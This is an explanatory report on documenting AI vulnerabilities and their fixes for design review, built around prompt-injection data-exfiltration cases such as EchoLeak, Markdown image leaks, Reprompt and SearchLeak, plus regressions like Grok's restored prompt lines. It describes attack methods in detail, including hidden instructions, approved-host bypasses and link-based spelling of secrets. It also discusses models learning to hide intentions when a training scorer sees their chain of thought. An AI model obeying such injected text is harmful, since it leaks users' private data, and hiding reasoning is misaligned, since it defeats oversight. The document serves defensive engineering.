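# Records of past AI vulnerabilities and fixes, and their use in design review

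## What a vulnerability record is and why AI systems need one

A vulnerability record is an organisation's notes on how its AI products have failed. The notes cover what happened, why, what the fix was, and how to check that it still works. Engineers use the record to write automated tests, review new designs and teach new colleagues.

Suppose a software company adds an assistant that summarises its customers' email. A stranger sends one customer a message containing instructions for the assistant. The assistant reads them along with the rest of the inbox and copies the contents of the customer's password-reset messages into the web address of an image. When the customer's device loads the image, the request sends that text to the stranger's server. A year earlier, another team at the company had found and fixed the same leak in a chatbot for shared documents, but the email team never heard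 about it.

The company is invented, but Microsoft uses almost exactly this attack, including the password resets and the fetched image, to explain the danger of letting a model read other people's text. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working version against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and later published it as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed it step by step in *EchoLeak*.

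Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, such as an email or web page, that a model obeys as if it were an instruction. Exfiltration is moving private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse, and the attacker is often the user. A red team is a group of people, often helped by software, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its failures.

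### Findings, attack patterns and incidents

A finding is a single demonstrated failure of a particular AI system. For example, a tester might show that a specific email caused one version of an assistant to leak certain files. Findings might come from a red team, a user, an outside researcher or software that monitors the product in use.

An attack pattern is the general form that many findings share, stated so that someone can recognise it in a different product. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". A variant is a changed form of a known attack that exploits the same underlying weakness. Willison describes the pattern as three conditions: the system can reach private data, it takes in text that an attacker may have written, and it has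 some way of sending data out. These conditions aren't specific to Copilot or email, so the email team in the example could have checked its design against them before writing any code. It would have found that an inbox is private, that strangers write to it, and that the summary window loads images.

"Incident" has no settled definition in this field. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for cases where a theoretical risk has turned into actual harm. By that definition, the EchoLeak vulnerability was serious but not an incident, because Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A collection limited to incidents would omit EchoLeak and every other vulnerability that researchers caught before it caused harm.

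Each entry in a vulnerability record is a written account of a finding or attack pattern, with its cause, its fix and the test that checks the fix. The record has to be useful to people who work on something else a year later. Most software companies already keep a list of bugs, but they use it to get faults closed. Its descriptions refer to the parts of one product, and there is little reason for anyone to read a ticket again after an engineer closes it.

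The cause is the easiest part of a vulnerability record to leave out. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, points out that attack software archives the attacks that worked but leaves implicit the conditions that let them work. The study's own method searches for those conditions, so each vulnerability it discovers shows where a repair should act. The method is a research tool, but a company's written entry can have the same gap. An entry that reads "A reference-style link in an email leaked data" is nearly useless to another team, whereas "The product loads images from addresses that the model composed after reading a stranger's text" gives them something to look for.

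### Five places where a fix can sit

An entry should name the fix location, which is the part of the system that holds the fix. This may be the prompt, the model's training, a filter, the application code, or permissions and configuration. All of these change for ordinary business reasons, and the person making the change may not know that a defence is there. If the change removes or weakens the fix, the failure can return, which engineers call a regression.

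The prompt, which holds the standing instructions an application gives the model before any user types a word, is the quickest place to put a fix. Microsoft (2025) describes one of its own defences, called Spotlighting, which relies on the prompt. The application marks all outside text by placing random symbols around it, putting a special character between its words, or encoding all of it. The prompt explains the marking and instructs the model not to follow instructions inside marked text. The defence needs both the marks and the explanation, but someone making the prompt shorter or friendlier could delete the explanation while the code continues to insert the marks. This is an inference from how the technique works, as nobody seems to have published a case of it happening.

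A fix can also be made by training the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team did this for Phi-3, a family of language models, through repeated rounds of attack and repair called break-fix cycles. A new version of the model goes through different training, so it may not keep the fix.

New versions can also introduce vulnerabilities that the old model did not have. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often understand base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, while smaller models may not. A malicious instruction hidden in base64 then fails against the small model only because the model cannot read it. Recording that attack as "blocked" is misleading, because it may well start working when the product moves to a larger model. They also found that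 the larger Phi-3 models followed users' instructions better, which customers want but which may also make a model easier to jailbreak.

Filters inspect the text that goes into a model or comes out of it. Copilot had both kinds, and EchoLeak got past them. The attackers worded their email as a request to its human reader, so the classifier that looks for injected instructions let it through. The output filter removed links written in the usual form of Markdown, a plain-text notation for links, images and headings, but missed reference-style links, which put the web address at the foot of the text. A product team can also undo a filter by moving it or switching it off. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for system designers, lists the drawbacks of layered defences, including slower responses and legitimate requests blocked by mistake. Complaints about these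 problems lead teams to loosen filters. The effect of moving a filter is harder to notice. A filter checks only the path it sits on, so it doesn't protect a new feature that calls the model by another path.

The application code is the conventional software around the model, including the code that displays the answer. When the outside researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through Markdown images, Microsoft says it responded with a block that does not depend on how the model behaves. Such a block can be very strong for the display it was written for, but a new display component, such as a preview pane or a faster way of showing replies, may load images under different rules. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes another attack on Copilot, in which a timing fault let an attacker's image tag take effect while the answer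 was still streaming onto the page.

Permissions and configuration determine what the system may access and whom it may contact. The last obstacle to EchoLeak was one such setting, a rule that let the browser load images only from approved domains. The attackers sent the data out through an approved Microsoft Teams address that would fetch any other address given to it.

The purpose of a new feature is often to widen a permission. In December 2025, OpenAI made a function that connects ChatGPT to services such as Gmail generally available. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* explains that an incoming email could then carry hidden commands to the model. A permission can also widen without anyone at the company changing it. Microsoft (2025) warned developers in April that a tool may change after a user has approved it and may then perform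 undeclared actions.

None of these five changes explains what happened with the email assistant at the start, because the new product never had the chatbot's fix. This is a recurrence, which means any reappearance of a recorded attack pattern, whether by regression, as a variant or in a new product. In a real case from December 2026, the researchers who discovered EchoLeak, by then at Cato Networks, reported three more email-borne leaks in Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

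### What "fixed" means for a model

A conventional software flaw is usually reproducible. The same input causes the same crash until the flaw is fixed. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to allow for this kind of variation even in a test that involved no attacker. They wanted to see whether an image generator would by default show a secretary as a woman and a boss as a man. They sent it each prompt 50 times, because a single picture would have been weak evidence, and labelled the pictures by hand.

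If someone tries last year's attack once and it fails, that doesn't show that the fix holds. A user's report may also be accurate even though the engineer who receives it cannot reproduce the failure. An entry therefore needs a success rate that states how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. The number of attempts needed can be calculated.

The second difference is what the fix does. Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Prompts and classifiers are probabilistic, and training belongs in that group too. Code and permissions can provide deterministic defences, which Microsoft prefers where possible.

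But the guarantee covers only a particular attack. The browser rule in EchoLeak was deterministic and blocked every domain that was not on the list. It did not fix the underlying weakness, which was that the model could not reliably tell an instruction from text it had been asked to read, so the attackers only needed another way to send data out. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, and that if the input includes private information, the model will output that too.

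One could reasonably object that a record of fixes is then a list of problems that were never really fixed. Their answer is that each repair makes an attack more expensive. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a memory error that was common in the early 2000s and is now mostly contained, though not gone. This is more a hope than a finding, and Copilot's record in 2026 does not yet support it. Still, it suggests that "fixed" in an entry means that an attack is less likely to succeed, or that one route is closed, on the version someone tested.

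### The question from 2018

AI developers adopted red teaming from the military and computer security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) recommended it for AI systems and listed open research questions. Two of these were whether any mechanisms exist "to promote the uptake of lessons" from red-team exercises, and what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system.

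Microsoft formally established its AI red team in the same year, at first to look for traditional security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine-learning models. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes, so the people who understand an attack and the people who understand its repair are on separate teams from the start and need a way to share what they know.

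Judging by the published literature, progress on the 2018 question has been slow. In 2021 Avin and colleagues wanted AI red teams to share experience across organisations, and observed that such exchange was "not currently commonplace". In 2025 *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* still had to argue that organisations should track, rank and fix the issues they find, then verify the fixes, and that red teaming without these steps is "merely a performative exercise".

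*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who do red teaming, reports that development is typically complete before red teaming begins, which makes any finding harder to act on. Microsoft's guide for designers recommends assessing injection risks earlier, while a team is still designing the interface, writing the prompt and planning the architecture. At that stage there is no product for a red team to attack, but designers can use what earlier red teams learned from other products if somebody wrote it down.

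### The path of an entry

Few organisations publish their internal records, so the process described here is a recommendation. Some of its steps are documented practice at particular companies, and others come from ordinary software engineering.

In the invented company, the record begins when a tester gets the document chatbot to leak a file through an image address. The tester repeats the attack and notes how often it works. Someone then writes the entry, which gives the cause, where the fix was made and the general pattern. This is the time to ask what else could fail in the same way. Microsoft says it does this for every issue reported to its security response centre, considering variants and the general class of issues as well as the specific report. After the image leak, it also blocked certain untrusted links. The practice is sound, though the later Copilot leaks cast some doubt on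 Microsoft's claim to follow it every time.

The next step is a regression test, an automated check run after each change to confirm that the recorded failure has not returned. It replays the attack when someone edits the chatbot's prompt or replaces its model. The test doesn't protect the email assistant, which nobody has designed yet.

The entry also needs to be written as a question for design review, in which people who can require changes examine a planned feature or change before anyone builds or releases it. The question might be, "Can this feature load an image whose address the model wrote after reading text from outside?" The email team would have had to answer yes, and could have changed the design before building the product. The entry can also be used to train new engineers, who get the chatbot's original design without the fix and have to find the leak.

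The last step is retirement, when someone takes the entry out of active use. A year of passed tests is a weak reason to retire an entry, since a model may pass only because it cannot read the attack. Better reasons are that the company has withdrawn the product or that the system can no longer send data out. Even then, the finding and the pattern should be considered separately. The company can drop the chatbot's test once it withdraws the chatbot, but it still needs the review question as long as it builds systems that read strangers' text.

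## How known attacks come back

A known attack can return in a new product, as a variant that gets past a narrow fix, or through a regression. Less obviously, engineers can repair a fault properly but leave in place the working practice that let it through, which then leads to another fault with a different technical cause. These routes overlap, and people outside a company often can't tell which one an attack took.

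### The same flaw in a new product

The best-documented case is the image leak, the flaw in the invented email assistant. It relies on how chat programs display images. The model produces plain text, and the chat program converts any Markdown in it into a formatted page. A Markdown image consists of a label and a web address. The reader's browser fetches the image without waiting for a click, and the request includes any private text added to the end of the address.

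Johann Rehberger demonstrated the leak in 2023 on Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and described the steps in *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He placed instructions on a web page, though a reader's comment or an advertisement on the page would also have worked. When a user asked Bing Chat about the page, the instructions told the model to carry on normally for two turns and then include an image in its reply. The image's address pointed to Rehberger's server and ended with an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, plus any passwords on the page. The browser sent this text to his server when it tried to load the image.

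Each part of this sequence worked as designed. Browsers are supposed to load images, and chat programs are supposed to display them. An engineer checking either part alone would find no bug, which probably helps explain why the leak kept turning up.

The fix is to stop the browser from contacting third-party servers just because the model's output links to them. This does not require the model to recognise an attack. Rehberger reported the leak on April 8, 2023, and Microsoft told him on June 15 that it had put a fix in place. As far as he could see from outside, the main change was a Content Security Policy, the kind of approved-host list that EchoLeak later bypassed. It allowed images to load from only a few Bing addresses. In July, Anthropic instead made users of its chatbot Claude click a button before an image would load. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability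 Fixed* describes that fix as imperfect but good enough to stop the automatic leak.

By the end of July 2023, the flaw and two workable fixes were public. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) listed eleven products in which he had found the leak, including five from Google and three from Microsoft, counting GitHub. The list reflects where one researcher looked, so it isn't evidence of which companies were worst. Still, eight of the eleven products came from two companies that each had other affected products of its own to learn from.

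Simon Willison has kept dated notes on leaks of this kind. Most of the later cases below come from two versions of his collection, *33 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* and *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. In rows marked "public", the date is that of his note.

| Product | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Reported April 2023, fixed June 2023 | Embrace The Red |
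| Claude (Anthropic) | Reported and fixed July 2023 | Embrace The Red |
| Bard (Google) | Public November 2023, when Google said it had fixed the leak | Willison |
| Writer | Reported November 2023, apparently fixed by December 18 | Willison |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | First fix December 2023, on the website only | Willison |
| NotebookLM (Google) | Reported December 2023, fixed April 2024 | Willison |
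| GitHub Copilot Chat | Public June 2024; GitHub blocked images from untrusted domains | Willison |
| Google AI Studio | Public August 2024 | Willison |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | Public October 2024; Mistral restricted images | Willison |
| Claude's iPhone app | Fix public December 2024 | Willison |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Reported January 2025, fixed May 2025 | Willison; Reddy and Gujral |
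| GitLab Duo | Public May 2025; GitLab restricted links and images to trusted domains | Willison |
| Agentforce (Salesforce) | Public September 2025 | Willison |
| Superhuman | Public January 2026, with a fix | Willison |
| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft) | Public May 2026 | Willison |

Some of the delays had little to do with forgetting earlier attacks, since a few vendors at first declined to treat the reports as vulnerabilities. The rows for ChatGPT and Claude are more instructive because the leak came back in a product whose maker had already accepted it as a vulnerability and fixed it.

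An image leak has to be fixed separately in every program that displays the model's answers. OpenAI's fix made the ChatGPT website check with a server whether an image address was safe before loading it. Rehberger found that the mobile apps lacked this check, and the macOS app lacked it too when OpenAI released it in 2024. An entry reading "ChatGPT: fixed, December 2023" would therefore have been true only of the website. Similarly, Claude's iPhone app got its fix about seventeen months after Claude's website did.

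A new feature can also make an old leak worse. In May 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory, which carries notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Rehberger showed that a hostile web page could write instructions into that memory. In an app without the image check, those instructions made ChatGPT leak every later conversation as the user typed it. The original finding was that one page could steal one conversation, which would have looked much less serious to anyone deciding how urgently to fix the remaining apps.

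### Variants that get past a narrow fix

Attackers have many times exploited a weakness in the list of approved image hosts. The list stops the browser from contacting an attacker's server directly, but an approved host may forward a request to another server or store what it receives where the attacker can read it.

In a little over two years, five companies made essentially the same mistake in their fixes, which was to approve a web address that outsiders could use. Google's Bard would load images only from Google's own domain, but in November 2023 Willison noted that researchers had got around this with Apps Script, a service that lets anyone run a small program at a Google address. Writer, a business writing assistant, approved the whole of Amazon's CloudFront, where anyone can rent space. Salesforce approved a domain whose registration had lapsed, so security researchers bought it. The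 email program Superhuman approved the address of Google Docs, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form will store whatever someone sends it. The fifth case was the Teams address in EchoLeak.

The longest public series of such attacks involves Microsoft's Copilot assistants. EchoLeak came first, and Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security that found it, describes an extensive search for a working attack. The researchers first had to make Copilot pick up the hostile email. Copilot searches a user's mail for passages relevant to the question, so they wrote one long email with sections on many office topics and repeated the instructions in each. They also told the "recipient" never to mention the email, which kept it out of the sources that Copilot cites. To get data out, they tried the approved hosts one at a time. A SharePoint address worked but required the victim to accept an invitation,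 so they kept looking and found a Teams address that required no action from the victim.

*Reprompt* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. The attack puts its instructions in a link. Many AI products accept a question as part of a web address, so one click opens the assistant with the question already asked. Varonis acknowledges that other companies had earlier described the same feature in ChatGPT and Perplexity. Copilot removed private data from an address before fetching it, but only on the first request, so the researchers told it to do everything twice. In their test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first address and left it in the second. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, so a single click could lead to a long series of questions about the user.

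Reprompt and EchoLeak exploited the same underlying weakness and used a web address to carry the data, but they had little else in common. Reprompt needed a click, and Copilot itself fetched the address, so the approved list for images was not involved. On January 14, Underhill (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* that Microsoft had patched Reprompt.

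Five months later the link trick worked again, in the enterprise product. Varonis had said in January that Reprompt did not affect business customers, and its *SearchLeak* (2026) says the researchers were surprised to see the technique work there. The rest of the chain resembled EchoLeak. The injected instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its title into an image address. Microsoft's protection turned such images into harmless text only after the answer was complete, which caused the timing fault that SC Media reported. The address belonged to Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches any picture a user links to. Bing's server then contacted the attacker's server, and the browser's list of approved hosts could not block that request because the browser did not make it.

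Aim Labs's 2025 account of EchoLeak already listed Bing as an approved host. Embrace The Red had also found that the main Bing address was one of the few still open after the June 2023 fix to Bing Chat, a different product. SearchLeak therefore used the same exit as EchoLeak, with a different Microsoft service passing the data along. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's July 2025 claim, published about two months after the EchoLeak fix, that it looks for variants of every reported issue.

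EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak are less closely connected than press coverage suggests. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* counts them as three disclosures in six months, each of which got past the protections from the previous fix. But EchoLeak became public in June 2025 and SearchLeak in June 2026. Reprompt attacked a different product from EchoLeak and sent data out by a different route, so nothing suggests that it had to get past EchoLeak's fix. Only SearchLeak has a good claim to be a variant of earlier attacks, and it draws on both of them.

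Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) was another attack on Copilot Personal that began with a link. According to the CoSnitch report, a question in the link only filled in the text box, and the user still had to press Enter, but a second, undocumented setting in the address removed that step. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's own explanation of why automatic questions were impossible. As in Reprompt, the data left when Copilot fetched an address containing it. CoSnitch went further by reaching connected services such as Gmail. A hostile web page could also write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory, much as Rehberger had shown with ChatGPT in 2024.

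Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, before the January patch for Reprompt, so the dates don't support calling CoSnitch a bypass of that patch. Microsoft already had the report of this closely related attack when it patched Reprompt, but didn't ship fixes for CoSnitch until August 18, 2026, seven months later.

Precise rules can also have a gap that somebody eventually finds. Anthropic allowed Claude to open web addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, but not addresses Claude composed itself. This blocks the ordinary leak completely. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul got around the rule. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a site with a link for every letter and had Claude spell out the user's name by choosing links. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally,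 and removed the permission. Willison had quoted that permission from the documentation ten months earlier, so anyone who asked what an attacker could do with a choice of links could have seen the gap.

Ordinary software gives some idea of how common variants are. Google's Project Zero team studies zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Maddie Stone, then on the team, reported in *Déjà vu-lnerability* (2021) that six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were close relatives of flaws already public. Her count for the first half of 2022 was at least nine out of 18, and Google's figure for the whole year was 17 out of 41.

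In some of the 2022 cases, engineers had blocked the path the first attack took without fixing the underlying flaw. In others, they had fixed the flaw properly, but a later change brought it back. These figures don't give the chance that any one fix will fail, because they count only flaws that attackers used and somebody noticed, and there is no matching count of fixes that held. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for AI products.

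### Fixes that a later change removes

A regression is harder to document from outside, because the evidence is in the company's own change history. For example, Rehberger had previously reported an image leak in Google AI Studio, a tool for trying out Google's models. When he tried again in August 2024, his old Markdown attacks worked occasionally. A simpler request for the image in HTML, the language of web pages, worked much better, and the program displayed the image.

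In his demonstration, a manager uploads a set of staff performance reviews, one of which contains hidden instructions. AI Studio then sends out a summary of each review, one request at a time, using transparent images one pixel wide.

Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* calls this an apparent regression or bypass, but adds that the behaviour might have been there all along, because AI Studio had never had a Content Security Policy. Google had made many changes since Rehberger's last visit. If the Markdown attack used to fail every time and now sometimes succeeded, a change had weakened a protection. If the HTML request had always worked, the first fix was too narrow. Dated test results would have shown which explanation was right, but Rehberger had only his own two visits. Google's reporting channel gave him no date for a fix, so he wrote publicly to a Google employee, and within 24 hours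 AI Studio was showing the image code as plain text.

xAI's account of its chatbot Grok is much clearer about the cause. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, some of them praising Hitler. In a public statement a few days later, xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model, which had brought a set of retired instructions back into Grok's prompt. The old lines told it, among other things, to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. By xAI's account the update was live for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the model itself. A safety test of the model alone would therefore have missed it. This explanation comes from the company whose product misbehaved, and no outsider has been able to check it, but the mechanism is plausible. Teams often leave old text in a codebase after they stop using it, and one changed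 condition can bring it back.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 discloses a failure that was harder to notice than Grok's. The company's filters for biological-weapons content were off for eleven months on its human-feedback platforms, where people rate the models' answers. A missing filter doesn't cause an error message, and people who receive answers it would have blocked have little reason to complain. Developers can catch this by sending a harmless test request that the filter should block through every path to the model, and raising an alarm if an answer comes back. The check works whether a platform lost its filters in an update or launched without them.

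### The same process failure with a different cause

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. But if the scorer used during training sees the reasoning, a model can score higher by writing reasoning that looks good. It may then learn to leave its bad intentions out of the text while still acting on them, so several developers try to hide the reasoning from the scorer.

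Anthropic has repeatedly exposed its models' chain of thought (CoT) during training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the history. With Claude Opus 4, people at Anthropic seem to have been unclear about whether they wanted to hide the reasoning. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed it in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. A separate technical error exposed it in about 8% of training episodes (individual attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage from Anthropic that a reader quotes below the post, the larger error occurred only in tasks that involved operating a computer screen, in office work, and in a small group of science and engineering tasks.

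Redwood argues that these cases are the same failure, though a bug tracker would list them as unrelated, one as an unclear policy and the other two as different faults. In its view, nobody made sure that the scorer never saw the reasoning, and Anthropic should have reworked its process after the small error in Opus 4.6. Redwood's explanation, which it says is a guess, is that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and no one was responsible for checking all of them.

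It also argues that the larger error was easy to find by reading 100 random examples of what the scorer received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The reader would still have to know what to look for, and Redwood thinks that not knowing this may have been part of the problem.

The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. At a rate of 0.01%, 100 samples would include no faulty ones about 99% of the time, and a reader would need roughly 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Redwood suggests an automatic test instead, which changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and scores the episode again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the scorer has access to the reasoning. The test doesn't depend on which bug exposed the reasoning,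 so it would also work on undiscovered bugs.

The damage so far may be small. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic reported the errors openly and relied little on reading the models' reasoning in its safety case, so it would not judge the company's other safety work by these errors. It worries that repeating such an error with later models could make safety tests misleading when they matter most. Anthropic has since frozen and re-certified its training environments.

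### What a record could have changed

A record would have helped most with the image leak. Google and Microsoft each had the finding and a fix in-house, and their reviewers could have caught the leak in NotebookLM or GitHub Copilot Chat before release by asking one question about image addresses. Writer and Mistral would have needed a record that included other companies' published findings. For the ChatGPT and Claude apps, it would help if the entry listed every program that displays answers, with a test for each.

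SearchLeak is the most frustrating case because all of its parts were public by January 2026. Reprompt had used the link, Willison had noted in May 2025 that text could get past a GitLab filter while an answer was still arriving, and EchoLeak had sent data out through an approved host. An entry with the question "Which approved hosts will fetch an address on request?" would have led somebody to check Bing, while one naming the Teams address would not have helped. The same question covers Bard. The Salesforce and Superhuman cases required a slightly broader question about who owns each approved host and what it stores.

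It is less clear how much a record would have helped with Reprompt. The Copilot team would have learned about the risk of questions in links from a record of outside research, but the other flaw, a safeguard that worked only once, seems to have been new. Repeating every request several times in testing might have exposed it by luck. A record could have done very little about CoSnitch, since Microsoft already had the report and the repair took eight months.

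In the AI Studio case, a saved test would have shown Google whether it was dealing with a regression, possibly before Rehberger did. In the Grok case, someone should have deleted the retired instructions. Failing that, checking the finished prompt for retired lines would have stopped the update, if someone had recorded which lines were retired and why. Finding the gap in Anthropic's filters required a check on the live platforms. An entry describing the filters would not have revealed the gap, even though it would have been accurate for all eleven months.

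Anthropic had already described the small reasoning leak in the system card it published alongside Opus 4.6, and the larger error was present in that same model. If the small leak had been filed under its technical cause, engineers would have fixed only that cause. Filing it as "the scorer can see the reasoning" would have given them a reason to test every training task for the same problem. Redwood thinks this test would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up and might have kept the larger error out of Mythos Preview.

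## What an entry contains and how it is classified

### From a report to an entry

An entry begins as a report, and the evidence for it can disappear quickly. The user may close the conversation, the hostile web page may go offline, and a few weeks later the product may be running a different model. Whoever receives the report should immediately save the original material, including the whole conversation, the file or page that contained the attack, and the time. A summary is a poor substitute because small changes in wording can determine whether an attack works.

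An engineer then repeats the attack on the same version of the product and records every result, including failures. The engineer also has to find out whether the reported harm was real. A chatbot that seems to reveal a stranger's health records may have invented them, and only the company can check them against its own data. Uzonyi (2026) writes in *URGENT* that this ambiguity was part of the trouble with his report of a leak between ChatGPT users. OpenAI reopened the report and then validated it. Most of the published story comes from Uzonyi himself, but Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the report, lists it as top priority, accepted and fixed.

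The next step is to check for duplicates. Roman Samoilenko found the image leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and Johann Rehberger found it independently a few days later, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*. These two reports need only one entry, since one fix would resolve both. The entry should keep both reports, because if two people can find a flaw independently within days of each other, attackers probably can too. Reports about different products need separate entries even when the attack is identical, because each product needs its own fix and test.

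Testers can trace a cause only so far into the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces harmful content, testers have little insight into why it did so or which other prompts would do the same. It is usually more productive to ask what allowed the model's output to do damage. For example, a tester can see that a program shouldn't have loaded an image from an address the model wrote, without knowing why the model followed instructions in a hostile document. For biased pictures or bad medical advice, there may be no faulty component outside the model, and then the entry should say that the cause is unknown.

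The entry then gives the general pattern, the fix and the name of an owner, who answers questions about the entry and updates it when the product changes. An owner on the product team is probably better than one on the red team, which may not hear that someone has rewritten the display code. It helps to name a team as well as a person, because the person may leave.

### Microsoft's scheme and what it leaves out

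Microsoft's red team has published the headings it uses to describe its findings. "System" is the model or application under test. "Actor" is the person the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intent. "Tactics, techniques and procedures", a phrase from military and computer security, covers the attack itself. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as gathering information; a technique is a method, such as a jailbreak; and a procedure is the steps that reproduce the attack. "Weakness" is the flaw that made the attack possible, and "impact" is what the attack led to.

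One of the team's case studies describes an application that uses generative AI to process video. The actor is a hostile user. The procedure is to scan the services the application uses, write a malicious m3u8 file (a kind of video playlist), submit it, and check the reply for details of the company's internal systems. The tactics are reconnaissance, initial access and privilege escalation. The weakness is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's own server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. It came from an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, rather than from the AI model. The impact is that an outsider gains access meant only for insiders.

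These headings describe the attack well, but none covers the fix, which the case study describes separately in its text. That makes sense for a red team that leaves repairs to the product teams. The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed one known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which also limits the damage from FFmpeg flaws that nobody has found yet.

Someone reviewing a new design needs to know about both repairs and where each one was made. More importantly, the reviewer needs the condition that must stay true, here "The component that opens customers' videos cannot reach the internal network." If an engineer later gives that component network access to download subtitles, the new FFmpeg is still installed and a test with the old malicious file still passes, but one of the two protections is gone. A reviewer who has the condition in writing can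 spot this from the design alone.

An entry should also list rejected fixes, with the reason for each, so that the next team doesn't propose them again. For example, the data in the Bard leak described in Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* went out through a Google address, which is a reason to reject the sensible-looking fix "Approve all our own addresses".

The remaining risk is whatever the fix doesn't cover, which an entry marked only "fixed" would leave out. When OpenAI added its check on image addresses to the ChatGPT website in December 2023, Rehberger tried to get text past it one character at a time, using a different image address for each letter and digit. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that nine of the 36 characters got through. Stealing a conversation this way would be slow and conspicuous, but it could be enough for a short password.

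The last two fields are a link to the regression test and a review date. Because a change may break the fix soon after a review, the entry should also list the kinds of change that should prompt an early review, such as a new display component or a new model.

### Fields for a system whose output varies

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry on language-model prompts in a public list of software weaknesses, advises developers to run the same test several times and to test again whenever they change the model or its weights. To follow this advice, developers need to know what the original tester ran, so a vulnerability entry needs to give the exact model version. A product name such as "Copilot" is not enough, because the company can replace the model behind it without changing the name.

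An entry also needs the full prompt, which includes the attacker's sentence, the application's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the system retrieved. All of these can affect the result. So can settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. MITRE has a separate weakness, CWE-1434, for products whose settings produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs.

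An entry should list the system's available tools, memory and connections to other services, because an attack that produces a rude sentence in a plain chatbot may send an email in an assistant with access to a mailbox.

The entry should name who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded, alongside the number of attempts and successes. Microsoft's red team finds that a language model is good enough at spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team uses human experts. Success rates from different judges aren't really comparable, and a new judge can make a model look safer when the model hasn't changed. For harmful content, the entry should also give the policy that the judge applied. A data leak is easier to score because the test is whether the attacker's server received a request.

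### A worked entry

The table below applies these fields to the leak that Rehberger demonstrated in Google AI Studio in August 2024. It uses only public information, so Google could presumably fill some of the gaps. The condition, test and review trigger are proposals.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | AI Studio sends private text from uploaded files to an outside server by loading an image |
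| Reporter | Johann Rehberger, outside researcher |
| Dates | Report to Google: unknown. Public acknowledgement by a Google employee: August 7, 2024 |
| System | Google AI Studio, with a Gemini model. Product build and model version: unknown |
| Actor | Someone who writes one of the documents that a user uploads |
| Prompt | Hidden text in one file asks for an HTML image for every file, with the file's name and a 60-word summary in each address. Rehberger published the full text |
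| Settings | Unknown |
| Tools | File upload, including zip archives. Others: unknown |
| Attempts and successes | Unknown. Markdown images worked occasionally and HTML images much better |
| Judge of success | Rehberger, by whether the data left for his server |
| Impact | The attacker receives a summary of each employee's performance review |
| Cause | The program displayed image code written by the model, and no Content Security Policy limited where images could come from |
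| Origin of the flaw | Unknown. Either a later change removed a protection or the HTML route was always open |
| Fix | AI Studio shows the image code as plain text |
| Fix location | Application code |
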